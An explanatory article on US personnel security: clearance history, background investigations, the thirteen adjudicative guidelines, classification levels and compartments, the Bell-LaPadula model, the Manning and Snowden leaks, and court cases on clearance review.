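# Security clearances, nuclear personnel reliability programs and continuous vetting

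## What personnel security decides

Personnel security officials decide who may read classified information, fill a sensitive government post or work on a nuclear weapon, and they continue to check the people they approve. In the United States, the best-known result is the security clearance, a formal finding that the government may trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. A clearance makes its holder eligible for access, but to get access to a particular piece of information, the holder also needs a job-related reason to see it.

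The officials who run these schemes usually assume that an applicant can do the work and assess whether she would misuse the access it gives her. Fences, guards and encryption keep strangers out, but they do little against a cleared insider, a person with authorised access who could misuse it, because that person has a badge and a valid password. Skill can increase the risk, since a capable systems administrator can copy more data and hide it better than a clumsy one.

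### Competence, reliability and loyalty

Competence is the ability to do the job. Reliability is the tendency to do it soundly day after day by following the rules, staying sober on duty and admitting mistakes. Loyalty concerns whose side the person is on.

Loyalty and reliability do not always go together. An officer devoted to her country can drink too much and leave a laptop on a train. A spy has good reason to be punctual, sober and careful with documents, since sloppy work draws attention. Arrests, debts and drinking leave records, but these bear mostly on reliability. Loyalty is much harder to judge because it is a matter of intention, and a person who means harm will try to hide it.

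In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission refused to restore the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. Nobody questioned his competence, and the commission's review board found him a loyal citizen. Two of the board's three members still recommended against restoring the clearance, citing among other things his disregard for security rules and a lack of candour in his testimony, and the commission then voted four to one against him. The Energy Secretary vacated that decision in 2022, saying the process had been flawed.

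*Federal Workforce* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists three decisions that vetting officials make: whether a person is eligible for access to classified information or a sensitive position, whether the person is suitable for government employment (or fit to serve as a contractor), and whether the person may use agency buildings and computer systems. Reliability matters in all three, while loyalty matters most in the first. Vetting does not cover competence, which hiring managers test separately.

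### From loyalty boards to a common standard

The American system began largely as an effort to find disloyal employees. In March 1947, early in the Cold War, President Truman signed Executive Order 9835, a binding instruction to the executive branch. Agencies set up boards to look for employees they had reasonable grounds to think disloyal. Belonging to a group on the Attorney General's list of subversive organisations counted against a person.

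President Eisenhower replaced that programme in April 1953 with Executive Order 10450, which tested reliability as well as loyalty. An agency head now had to find that employing someone was clearly consistent with national security, and the grounds for doubt included treason, drunkenness, drug addiction, dishonesty and exposure to pressure. The order also required agency heads to designate sensitive positions and to match the depth of each investigation to the harm the position's holder could do. Both ideas are still in use. The grounds also included "sexual perversion", which agencies used to dismiss thousands of gay men and lesbians, often on the theory that they were vulnerable to blackmail. Officials took some four decades to abandon the belief that gay people were likely to betray secrets.

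President Clinton's Executive Order 12968, of August 1995, set one standard for access to classified information across the executive branch. The facts must indicate that a person is loyal to the United States, honest, reliable, discreet and of sound judgement, and free from conflicting allegiances and the potential for coercion. Coercion is a separate concern from loyalty, because a loyal person may still hand over secrets under threat. Any doubt counts against the applicant. An agency that turns someone down must give a written explanation and a chance to seek review, and it may not infer anything from sexual orientation alone. President Obama revoked the 1953 order in January 2017, and Clinton's remains the basis of the clearance system.

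### Four steps

Before investigating a person, the employing agency assesses how much damage someone in that job could do, which determines how deep the investigation will go. Agencies have sorted investigations into five tiers but are moving to three under Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of personnel vetting that began in 2018. According to GAO, the low tier covers low-risk, non-sensitive jobs and passes for buildings and systems. The moderate tier covers eligibility for Secret information and moderate-risk "public trust" posts. The high tier covers eligibility for Top Secret information and the riskiest public trust posts. Public trust posts carry no national security duties, but their holders could still do serious harm through misconduct. Biometric Update's *DCSA rolls out continuous vetting for 'non-sensitive' federal workforce* gives law enforcement, aviation security and the protection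 of government computer systems as examples.

The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire, and investigators check the answers and gather more information. *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026), by a former CIA official, describes inquiries into employment, finances, foreign contacts, travel, criminal conduct and drug use, with interviews of employers, neighbours, friends and relatives. Applicants to the CIA also take a polygraph test. The whole process took the official about six months.

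An adjudicator then reads the record that others have gathered, weighs the favourable facts along with the rest, and decides whether to grant or deny eligibility. If another agency has already cleared the person, the new employer can accept the earlier finding, a practice called reciprocity.

The last step is continued monitoring, because a person found eligible at 25 may no longer be a good risk at 40, after a divorce, a gambling habit or an approach from a foreign intelligence service. Agencies used to repeat the background check every five or ten years. They now rely on continuous vetting, in which automated systems search criminal, financial and other records and flag possible problems for a person to review. An adjudicator can revoke eligibility based on the results. The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program, for people who work with nuclear weapons, adds its own certification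 and closer monitoring.

### Who does what

Several officials share responsibility for these steps. The President sets the rules by executive order, within the limits of statute. In a 2008 order, President George W. Bush created the Security, Suitability and Credentialing Performance Accountability Council, whose four principal members divide the policy work. The deputy director for management at the White House budget office chairs the council. The Director of National Intelligence writes and oversees policy on eligibility for classified information and sensitive positions. The director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, does the same for suitability and for passes to buildings and systems. The Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence and security oversees the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of the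 fieldwork.

According to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), DCSA performs about 95 per cent of the government's background investigations. About two dozen other bodies, including the CIA, the FBI and the State Department, can carry out some or all of their own. Justin Overbaugh, then DCSA's acting director, gave the volume for fiscal year 2025 in his testimony to a House committee, *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System* (2026): 426,400 investigations at Secret level, 142,800 at Top Secret level and 423,300 for suitability. There were also about 1.6 million quick criminal-history checks. More than two in five of the investigations in the first three groups therefore concerned fitness for employment, not access to classified information. Overbaugh also described an agency "in the midst of an identity crisis", cobbled together from disparate programmes, and said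 that earlier leaders had given Congress too rosy a picture. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, named Joseph Tonon as DCSA's permanent director in May 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)*.

The employing agency rates the position before the investigation and, in most cases, adjudicates afterward. More than a hundred departments and agencies and thousands of contractors take part. The Defense Department is the large exception, since DCSA both investigates and adjudicates for the department and for cleared industry. Defense Department personnel and contractors make up over nine tenths of the people with national security eligibility, so DCSA handles both steps for most people who have it.

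### How many people

Official counts of the cleared population are less exact than one might expect. A section of the U.S. Code, *Reports on security clearances*, requires the President to send Congress a count for each clearance level by 1 February each year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* reported that the October 2012 count of 4,917,751 people was only the third that officials had ever prepared for the whole government. The 2019 count was 4.2 million people eligible for classified information, including 1.3 million at Top Secret level. It was still the latest that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had released when the trade site ClearanceJobs published *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022).

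GAO reports that about 5.4 million people were eligible for access to classified information or to hold a sensitive position on 1 October 2022, including about 5 million in the Defense Department or its contractors. This is the most recent government-wide figure with both a date and a definition, but it overstates the number of clearances in the narrow sense because it includes people eligible only for sensitive positions. Later official figures are lower and less precise. DCSA's director told reporters in December 2024 that the agency had enrolled "roughly four million clearance holders" in continuous vetting, according to Defense One (2025), and a GAO witness spoke of "over four million" in February 2026, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2026). It seems safest to put the number of people with clearances or equivalent eligibility between 4 and 5.5 million.

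GAO's findings are a good reason not to draw a stronger conclusion. GAO checked 28 statistics on the size of this population from seven selected agencies and found 14 inaccurate and 10 incomplete. Agencies are supposed to enter the same head count in two fields of the reporting form, but five of the seven had entered different numbers.

Far fewer people have access to classified material than are eligible for it. *Clearance Reform Progress Report Shows Improvement on Key Metrics* (Kyzer, 2024) lists 5.2 million people as eligible and 2.4 million as "in access", meaning they currently have permission to see such material. Those numbers may leave out the civilian agencies, because the equivalent entry in the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* covers only the Department of War.

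The wider vetted workforce also includes people who will never see classified information but whose employer has checked their background. When the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency began extending continuous vetting to non-sensitive public trust staff in 2024, it expected to add more than a million people. Adding them to GAO's 5.4 million gives at least 6.4 million, though the sum combines rounded figures from different years. The total also leaves out staff in low-risk posts, whom agencies are due to start enrolling in fiscal year 2027 under guidance that the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* describes.

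### Two kinds of error

Any screen of this size will make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a person whom the screen marks as a risk but who would never have misused access. For example, an agency might refuse a translator because she has large debts and a brother abroad, although she would have kept every secret for thirty years. A false negative is a person who passes the screen and then misuses access, such as an engineer with a spotless record who gets a clearance and two years later sells drawings to a foreign government.

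Given the same evidence, a stricter adjudicator will have fewer false negatives and more false positives. The rule that doubt counts against the applicant favors strictness, which harms people like the translator and the offices that needed her. The extent of this harm is hard to measure. A false negative may come to light through an arrest, perhaps many years later, but a false positive almost never does, because someone refused access cannot show that she would not have misused it.

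GAO found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence measures agencies' progress only against goals for speed, and that its overall aim, to establish and maintain a trusted workforce, is too broad for anyone to compare planned results with actual ones. Alissa Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting*, testified for GAO that the fastest 90 per cent of initial Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114. These figures call for caution because 36 of the 42 timeliness statistics that GAO had tested for 2024 were wrong, and the most common mistake made the process look faster than it was.

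## Clearance levels, compartments and need-to-know

A person needs a clearance, a job-related reason and separate approval to read about some specially protected subjects. These requirements limit the information that a spy with a clearance can disclose.

### Levels and compartments

Clearances take their names from the levels of classified information: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines each level by the harm one could reasonably expect from an unauthorised disclosure: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The order gives no scale for distinguishing these degrees, but the official who classifies a document must be able to identify or describe the damage. If she has significant doubt about the level, she must choose the lower one, and if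 she significantly doubts that the document should be classified at all, she must leave it unclassified. Doubt about an applicant for a clearance, by contrast, leads to refusal.

If clearance levels were the only control, everyone with a Top Secret clearance would be eligible to see every Top Secret document. Agencies therefore put their most sensitive material into compartments, which people need separate approval to access. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is material about intelligence sources, methods and analysis that agencies handle this way. SCI is not a fourth clearance level, since a Secret document can also belong to a compartment.

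The markings on a document show which approvals its reader needs. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016), a report on Edward Snowden, carried "Top Secret" at the top of each page, followed by the codes HCS, SI and TK. These cover reporting from human sources, intercepted communications and satellite intelligence. A reader needed Top Secret eligibility and approval for all three. Two other markings barred sharing the report with foreign nationals and required consent from the agencies that had supplied the information before anyone passed it on.

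Special access programmes give similar protection to other secrets, such as new weapons. The Air Force developed the F-117 stealth aircraft inside one. Unless the President authorises otherwise, only five cabinet members, the Director of National Intelligence and their principal deputies may create such a programme. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must find that the information is exceptionally threatened or vulnerable and that the ordinary criteria for access at its classification level would not protect it. They must also keep the number of programmes to a minimum, limit each one to a reasonably small number of people, and review each one every year.

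The Energy Department, which builds and maintains nuclear warheads, has its own names for eligibility. It grants a Q authorisation, roughly equivalent to Top Secret, and an L authorisation, roughly equivalent to Secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about weapon design and the production of nuclear material is "Restricted Data" from the moment someone creates it, without any official deciding to classify it. Someone with an L may see Restricted Data only up to the Confidential level and needs a Q for Secret Restricted Data.

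### The access rule

Let L(p) be a person's level and C(p) the set of compartments she has joined, and let L(d) and C(d) be the level and compartments marked on a document. She may read the document only if:

- L(p) ≥ L(d), so that her level is at least the document's;
- C(p) ⊇ C(d), so that she holds every compartment on the document;
- she has a need-to-know, meaning that she requires the information for an authorised government task.

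Anyone given access to classified information must also have signed a non-disclosure agreement. In an emergency, however, an agency head may disclose classified information to an ineligible person to respond to an imminent threat to life. Agencies may also waive need-to-know for historians, and for former presidents and some of their senior appointees.

For example, take three documents about North Korean smuggling at sea. The first is a patrol schedule, marked Secret. The second is a transcript of a smuggler's radio call, marked Top Secret and SI. The third is an assessment of a port, based on intercepts and satellite images and marked Top Secret, SI and TK. Webb plans naval patrols, Ruiz tracks the smugglers' ships, and Hale studies Russian air defences.

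| | Patrol schedule (Secret) | Radio call (Top Secret, SI) | Port assessment (Top Secret, SI, TK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb (Secret, no compartments) | May read | Fails on level and compartment | Fails on level and compartments |
| Ruiz (Top Secret, SI) | May read | May read | Fails on compartment (no TK) |
| Hale (Top Secret, SI, TK) | Fails on need-to-know | Fails on need-to-know | Fails on need-to-know |

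Hale has the most approvals but is not allowed to read any of the three documents. A computer that compared only levels and compartments would give her all of them, because the markings don't refer to her job. The radio call might tell Webb where to send a ship, but he lacks the approvals to read it. Ruiz can write him a Secret warning that gives the ship's position but leaves out how the government learned it.

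The port assessment carries two compartments because its author combined material from both. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives the general rule that a document made from two others takes the higher of their levels and all the compartments of both. The number of possible labels grows quickly as compartments are added, though agencies use few of those labels. Sandhu cites a military example with four levels, including Unclassified, and eight compartments, which allowed 1,024 labels, of which 21 were in use.

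### What the software may do

A filing clerk can apply the first two tests by looking at a badge and a cover sheet. Computers made this harder in the 1960s, when time-sharing let people with different clearances work on one machine at once. *Computer Security and the U.S. Military*, a 1997 history, finds that *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997)

's own subject, a distinct concern with the security of shared computers, had come into focus by 1967.

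The Air Force then paid for research at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit contractor, where Bell and LaPadula (1973) expressed the first two tests mathematically in *Secure Computer Systems*. Their model has "subjects", which are running programs that act for users, and "objects", such as files. The system is secure if every subject with current access to an object has a high enough level and all the object's compartments. They proved that a system that starts secure stays secure if each step adds only accesses that pass this check and changes no labels. The proof is by induction. At each step, the old accesses remain valid because no label has changed, and the new ones are valid because they passed the check.

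A second version of the theorem lets clearances rise and classifications fall while the system runs. Under this version, a system that lowered every file to Unclassified would count as secure, because every access would pass the check. John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory made this objection well known in the 1980s. The theorem shows that a system follows its labels, but someone still has to make sure the labels are right.

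The system must also control writing. Suppose Ruiz has the radio transcript open in a text editor, and the editor copies a paragraph into a Secret file. Webb can now read the paragraph, and the checks are correct to let him, because the file is labeled Secret. Bell and LaPadula noticed a form of this gap in their first volume and closed it in the second with a rule they called the *-property (pronounced "star property"). In its usual modern form, a program may write only to files whose label is at least as high as its own. The slogan "no read up, no write down" combines this rule with the one on reading.

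The rule applies to software because a trustworthy user may be running an untrustworthy program. In Sandhu's example, a man edits a colleague's confidential file with a text editor supplied by a third person. The editor works as advertised, but it also secretly copies the file and gives the editor's author permission to read the copy. Under the *-property, an editor running at Secret level can only make a copy marked Secret or higher, which an author without a clearance cannot open. AI agents also act for a user, and their designers face a version of the same problem.

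The model assumes that users themselves can be trusted. To write his warning to Webb, Ruiz logs in at Secret level, where his programs cannot open the transcript, and types from memory what he judges safe. Some programs also need an exemption, for instance to remove sensitive details from a report before releasing it. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) therefore allows trusted subjects to ignore the *-property, but only after someone has shown that they will not mix levels in the way the rule is meant to prevent.

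A hostile program can still signal to a lower level without writing a file, for example by filling and freeing the computer's memory in a pattern that another program can detect. The model also does not separate people with the same label. If the person who wrote the hostile editor also had a Secret clearance, Sandhu notes, these controls would not stop him from reading the copy.

### Why need-to-know is the weakest test

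Among people with the same clearance level and compartments, only need-to-know limits who sees what, and it depends on someone's opinion of what a job requires. By rule, the person who holds the information decides, after checking the requester's identity and clearance. When documents were kept in safes, a colleague had to ask for one, which gave the holder a chance to question the request. Even then, the holder had little reason to refuse, because refusing could delay a colleague's work and start an argument, while any harm from sharing a document unnecessarily was unlikely to be traced back to the holder.

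Shared networks let people open files without first asking for them. Whoever sets up a shared site usually gives a whole group permission in advance, and after that nobody decides whether a particular member needs a particular file. Agencies gave groups access this way on a much larger scale after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks, urged them in 2004 to replace "need to know" with "need to share". The State Department made many of its diplomatic cables available on SIPRNet, the Defense Department's worldwide network for Secret information, which hundreds of thousands of people could use.

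The Obama administration's 2009 order requires agencies to prevent unnecessary access to classified information, but also to make it accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the conditions for access. An agency may share another agency's classified information without its permission, unless the originating agency has marked the information to forbid this.

Systems administrators are the hardest case. They do not need to read the files on the servers they run, but moving, backing up and repairing those files often requires privileges that let them open almost anything. Bell would exempt a program from the *-property only after a demonstration of how it behaves. Nobody can give that kind of demonstration for a human administrator, so agencies rely on the administrator's clearance.

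### Manning and Snowden

Chelsea Manning, then an Army private known as Bradley Manning, worked as an intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad from late 2009. She had a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information. Her job was to assess threats in her brigade's area, but she could reach far more than that through SIPRNet. She copied hundreds of thousands of field reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, assessments of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay and about 250,000 diplomatic cables, and gave them to WikiLeaks. She carried some of the material out on discs labelled as music. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* reports that WikiLeaks published more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents. A court martial sentenced Manning to 35 years in 2013, and President Obama commuted most of the sentence in 2017.

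She passed the first two tests for nearly everything she took and failed only on need-to-know, which the network did not check. Afterwards the Defense Department restricted copying to removable media on its Secret computers, and the State Department withdrew its cable database from SIPRNet. In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587. Defense Daily reported that it required agencies to name a senior official to oversee the sharing of classified information and to set up programmes to detect and prevent insider threats.

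Snowden began his mass downloads nine months later, in July 2012. He was a Dell contractor working as a systems administrator at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii, and his job included moving large numbers of files between servers. According to the House Intelligence Committee, none of his methods required advanced computer skills. He used two ordinary bulk-downloading tools, which the agency kept on its classified networks for administrators, and wrote short scripts to list the addresses of the pages he wanted. He used his administrator's privileges to search colleagues' personal network drives, and he got several co-workers to give him their credentials, which let him reach material that his own account could not open. One of these co-workers later lost their clearance and resigned.

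Another administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive held far more data than most and asked him about it. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. His job involved moving files in bulk, so his colleague had little to distinguish theft from routine work.

Snowden flew to Hong Kong in May 2013 and gave documents to journalists. The House Intelligence Committee says he removed more than 1.5 million, though its press release calls this figure an estimate. The committee's account of his character and motives needs caution because its staff did not interview him or his NSA co-workers. A critique from The Century Foundation, a think tank, called the published summary "aggressively dishonest" and one-sided. The committee's account of how he got the files is better supported because it draws on the NSA's own technical review.

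The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, responded in 2013 by announcing that administrators would need a second person present for certain tasks, and that the agency would cut the number of administrators by about 90 per cent. Three years later, the House committee cited an inspector general's finding that the NSA had not yet properly implemented its post-Snowden security improvements. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard technician who posted Top Secret documents online in 2022 and 2023, also had his access through a computer-support job. In June 2026, President Trump rescinded earlier cybersecurity directives and formally made the NSA the national manager for the security of systems that handle classified information, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026).

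### The cost of not sharing

Tighter compartments would have kept much of this material from Manning and Snowden, but they would also keep information from people who could use it. That loss is harder to see than the damage from a leak. After a leak, the government can list the documents and estimate the cost, which the House committee put at hundreds of millions of dollars for Snowden, with billions to follow. Usually nobody finds out when an analyst misses a connection because she never saw the rest of the evidence.

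The 11 September attacks are an exception, because several inquiries reconstructed who had known what. By early 2000 the CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a visa for the United States, and that his associate Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The agency did not put the two men on a watchlist until late August 2001. An FBI analyst then misread the rules separating intelligence work from criminal cases and kept an experienced New York investigator out of the search. Both men helped hijack the plane that struck the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission thought detaining them could have derailed the plot.

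This case is weaker evidence for wide access than it appears. The CIA's inspector general found that 50 to 60 people, including officers on loan from the FBI, read at least one of the relevant cables in early 2000. Some of these readers could have acted on the information, but none of them made sure that the right office did. Putting the cables on a larger network would have helped only if someone there had known to look for them.

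An analyst who makes a useful connection typically reads a few dozen documents, while Manning and Snowden each copied hundreds of thousands or more. Agencies can therefore limit bulk downloads, block removable media and record administrators' searches without hindering ordinary readers much. These measures seem a better response to the two cases than a general return to small compartments. They would do little against a spy who memorises the name of one foreign agent, so limiting secrets of that kind to a few readers is worth the delay it causes.

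## Background investigation and adjudication

People cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. An employer must offer them a job that requires one and then sponsor them. Dana Keller, a hypothetical applicant, is a radar engineer whom a defence contractor wants for Top Secret work. She is good at her job and has never been in trouble, but she owes $41,000 in hospital bills from her late husband's last illness.

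### The questionnaire

Applicants for a security clearance start with Standard Form 86 (SF-86), the questionnaire for national security positions, which is more than a hundred pages long in print. They list their homes and jobs from the past ten years and name people who can confirm them. They also answer questions about their relatives, foreign contacts, travel, arrests, drug use and debts. Most questions about conduct go back seven years, but a few, such as those about terrorism, cover the applicant's whole life. Deliberately giving a false answer is a federal crime.

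Investigators use an applicant's answers both as leads and as a test of her candour. Under the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (ODNI, 2017), the Director of National Intelligence's common rules for clearance decisions, an applicant can be denied a clearance for deliberately omitting a relevant fact, even if the fact itself would not have counted against her. An applicant who corrects an omission before anyone confronts her about it has a good chance of repairing the damage.

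For more than 30 years, the government has used the SF-86 and, for less sensitive jobs, two shorter forms. A single Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, with simpler wording and a separate question about marijuana, will replace all three. According to the Performance Accountability Council, agencies collected only a little over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026, mostly from people already in the system who were due for a five-year update. The council wants every applicant to use the new form by September 2027.

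In the same quarter, investigating agencies sent back 2.9 per cent of submissions before investigating them, often because fingerprints were missing or the employer had ordered the wrong level of investigation. Rejections took an average of 12.5 days to resolve.

### Checks and interviews

Investigators compare Keller's answers with FBI criminal records, credit reports, court files, school and employment records, and any earlier government files on her. For a Secret clearance, they rely mainly on these records and interview people only if something needs explaining. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant and people who know her, including some she did not suggest.

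In its June *Strategic Execution Plan*, DCSA (2026) set a goal of making virtual interviews the default during fiscal years 2026 to 2028. The switch would reduce travel and should shorten investigations, but DCSA offered no evidence on whether investigators learn as much from virtual interviews as from in-person ones.

Agencies are phasing out the five old investigation tiers. Tier 1 was for low-risk jobs, Tiers 2 and 4 for moderate-risk and high-risk public trust posts, and Tiers 3 and 5 for Secret and Top Secret clearances. Tiers 2 and 3 merge into the new moderate tier and Tiers 4 and 5 into the high one, so an employee who moves from a public trust post to a clearance at the same tier should not need a new full investigation. In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards, and the rest have until September 2027.

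Across all cases, DCSA's moderate-tier investigations took an average of 57 days in the spring of 2026, and its high-tier investigations took 82. Agencies let most new employees start work before the results are in, based on a preliminary check. A later section covers this arrangement.

### The thirteen guidelines

An adjudicator now reads Keller's file against thirteen guidelines. Each guideline sets out a concern, the facts that could raise it and the facts that could ease it. The 2017 version of the guidelines replaced all earlier ones, including a 1997 set that the Energy Department had kept in its own regulations.

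| Guideline | Concern | A typical mitigating fact |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance | Support for espionage, sabotage, terrorism or the overthrow of the government | She did not know of a group's unlawful aims and left when she learned of them |
| B. Foreign influence | A relative, friend or investment abroad could divide her loyalty or expose her to pressure | The contact is casual and rare |
| C. Foreign preference | She has acted as if she preferred another country, or has hidden a foreign passport | Her second citizenship came from her parents or birthplace |
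| D. Sexual behaviour | Conduct that is criminal, shows poor judgement or invites blackmail | The conduct is private, consensual and discreet |
| E. Personal conduct | Dishonesty, rule-breaking or refusal to cooperate with vetting | She corrected a false answer before anyone challenged it |
| F. Finances | Debt may tempt her into crime, and unexplained wealth may come from it | Illness or job loss caused the debt, and she has dealt with it responsibly |
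| G. Alcohol | Heavy drinking impairs judgement and self-control | She has completed treatment and kept to its advice |
| H. Drugs | Illegal use impairs judgement and shows disregard for the law | She has stopped and accepts in writing that any further use may end her eligibility |
| I. Psychological conditions | Some conditions impair judgement or reliability | The condition responds to treatment, and she follows it |
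| J. Criminal conduct | Offences cast doubt on her willingness to obey rules | The offence is long past and she has worked steadily since |
| K. Protected information | She has mishandled secrets, even through carelessness | The lapse was accidental, and she reported it at once |
| L. Outside activities | Other work conflicts with her security duties | She gave up the work on learning of the conflict |
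| M. Information technology | She has misused computer systems | The misuse was minor and meant only to get work done |

The first three guidelines concern loyalty most directly, and the others mostly concern reliability or exposure to pressure. Guideline A states that "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators," so an adjudicator can find reasons to doubt an applicant's loyalty but can never confirm it. A recruited spy who pays her bills and does not reveal her views may raise no concern under any of the thirteen guidelines.

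The adjudicator has to weigh the good and bad facts together, which officials call the whole-person concept. The adjudicator considers nine factors: how serious the conduct was, its circumstances, how often and how recently it happened, the person's age at the time, whether she acted voluntarily, whether she has changed, why she did it, whether it exposes her to pressure, and whether it is likely to happen again. Under nine of the thirteen guidelines, conduct far enough in the past can stop counting against an applicant.

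ODNI does not assign points or weights to the facts an adjudicator considers. One serious fact may be enough to deny a clearance, and several small ones that would not matter alone may together show poor judgement. Adjudicators can therefore treat a widow with hospital bills differently from a gambler who owes the same amount, but two conscientious adjudicators can also disagree about the same file.

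Congress has removed some of adjudicators' discretion. The Bond Amendment, a 2008 law, bars agencies from clearing current illegal drug users, with no waivers allowed. People who have served at least a year in prison on a sentence of more than a year, or who were dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, need a waiver to access compartmented intelligence, special access programmes or Restricted Data. In doubtful cases, adjudicators can grant a clearance with conditions, such as regular financial statements, extra monitoring or narrower access.

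### Automated approval and AI

If Keller had no debts and wanted only a Secret clearance, an adjudicator might never read her file. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) describes eVetting, a service in which software decides cases with no issues, or only low-risk ones, using rules that the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Personnel Management have approved. It began with Secret-level cases and now also covers moderate-risk public trust posts. The council says eVetting gets people to work more than 20 days sooner. By June 2026, 39 agencies used it, up from 12 in fiscal year 2018, against a target of 68.

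The software applies fixed rules, so an official can check why a case passed. It approves the easy files and leaves the rest to people, so its only possible mistake is to approve someone it should not have. That risk is reasonable if a human reviewer would also have found nothing in a clean file, which is probably true. However, a spy with a prepared background would aim to have this kind of file.

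DCSA is also trying out AI on harder work. In June 2026, DCSA official Mark Nehmer said the agency was using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then bring them to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). He did not name the systems. In the plan it published the same month, DCSA promised tools to support adjudicators and send them cases according to risk, and said that "people will own every trust decision". It also aims to have at least ten AI pilots in routine use by early 2027.

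Whether people will be responsible for clearance decisions depends on which small decisions the tools make. Sorting a credit report into categories is clerical work, but choosing which of forty facts an adjudicator sees first can determine the outcome, especially if she has a quota to meet. DCSA has not published error rates for these tools or explained how eVetting, which already clears people without a human reader, fits the promise that people will be responsible for the decisions. DCSA told reporters in the autumn that its polygraph research uses no generative AI, according to Defense News' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026), but that statement does not cover adjudication.

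### Greene and the right to a hearing

Keller has a right to know the case against her largely because of William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who ran a company in Maryland that made equipment for the Navy. In 1953 the Secretary of the Navy told the company that Greene's access to classified material was inconsistent with national security. The allegations concerned Communist associations, including those of his former wife, and his contacts with Soviet officials, whom he said he had met on business. The company let him go. He had earned $18,000 a year and later worked as a draftsman for $4,400.

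The board that heard Greene's case relied on reports from informants whom he could not question and whose names he did not know. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) the Supreme Court ruled for him, eight to one. Chief Justice Warren wrote that neither Congress nor the President had clearly authorised the Defense Department to take away a man's profession without letting him confront his accusers. The court did not decide whether the Constitution guarantees that right, so the government could still have explicitly authorised hearings without confrontation. Instead, President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10865, of February 1960, gave contractors' employees a written statement of reasons, a hearing and, with exceptions for some confidential sources, the right to cross-examine witnesses.

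The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) holds those hearings today. Suppose DCSA finds two problems in Keller's file, the unpaid hospital bills and a $6,000 credit card debt that she left off her form. She receives a statement of reasons that lists the debts under Guideline F and the omission under Guideline E. She admits or denies each allegation and asks for a hearing. A government lawyer has to produce substantial evidence for each allegation she denies. This is a low standard, requiring only enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept. Keller then has to persuade an administrative judge that her clearance is clearly consistent with the national interest.

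The hospital bills should not decide the case against her if she can show that she has a repayment plan and has kept to it. The undisclosed credit card debt is a more serious problem because Guideline E covers deliberate omissions, so the judge has to decide whether she forgot the debt or hid it. If she is believable and the account was old, she will probably win. But if the lender wrote to her the week before she signed the form, she may well lose, even though the debt was no worse than the ones she disclosed.

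Either side can appeal to a board of DOHA judges, which looks for legal and factual errors but takes no new evidence. Government employees and service members have weaker protections. The 1995 order gives them written reasons, a chance to reply and appear in person, and an appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

### Egan and the limits of review

Thomas Egan took a job as a labourer at the Navy's Trident submarine base in Washington State in 1981. Every job at the base was sensitive, so he needed a clearance to keep his, and he could not board the submarines until he had one. In 1983 the Navy told him it intended to deny him the clearance. It cited convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier gun convictions that he had left off his job application, and past drinking problems.

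Egan replied that he had served his sentences, had not thought the form covered convictions that old, and had gone three years without a drinking problem. He also sent favourable reports from his supervisors. These would all be recognised arguments under the present guidelines: time and good work under Guideline J, an honest misreading under E, and sobriety under G. The Navy still denied him a clearance, then dismissed him for not having one.

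Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissal. The first official to hear the case ruled for him, but the full board ruled against him. A federal appeals court then held that the board should have examined the Navy's reasons, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to three in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Justice Blackmun wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance. Granting one is a prediction about future behaviour, and he thought outsiders were badly placed to second-guess it. He also wrote that the "clearly consistent" test, carried over from the 1953 order, meant that officials "should err, if they must, on the side of denials".

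The Merit Systems Protection Board can still check that an agency followed its procedures and refused the clearance, but it can't review whether the refusal was sensible. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), brought by a CIA technician dismissed over his homosexuality, the Supreme Court left a narrow opening for constitutional claims. For almost everyone else, the agency's decision is final.

### How often officials refuse

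Few official denial rates are available. The law that requires an annual count of clearances also requires intelligence agencies to report the percentage of reviews that end in denial or revocation. In reports from the early 2010s, that percentage ranged from under 1 per cent to several per cent. Rates quoted for the Defense Department are usually in the low single digits, but the department publishes no regular series to check them against.

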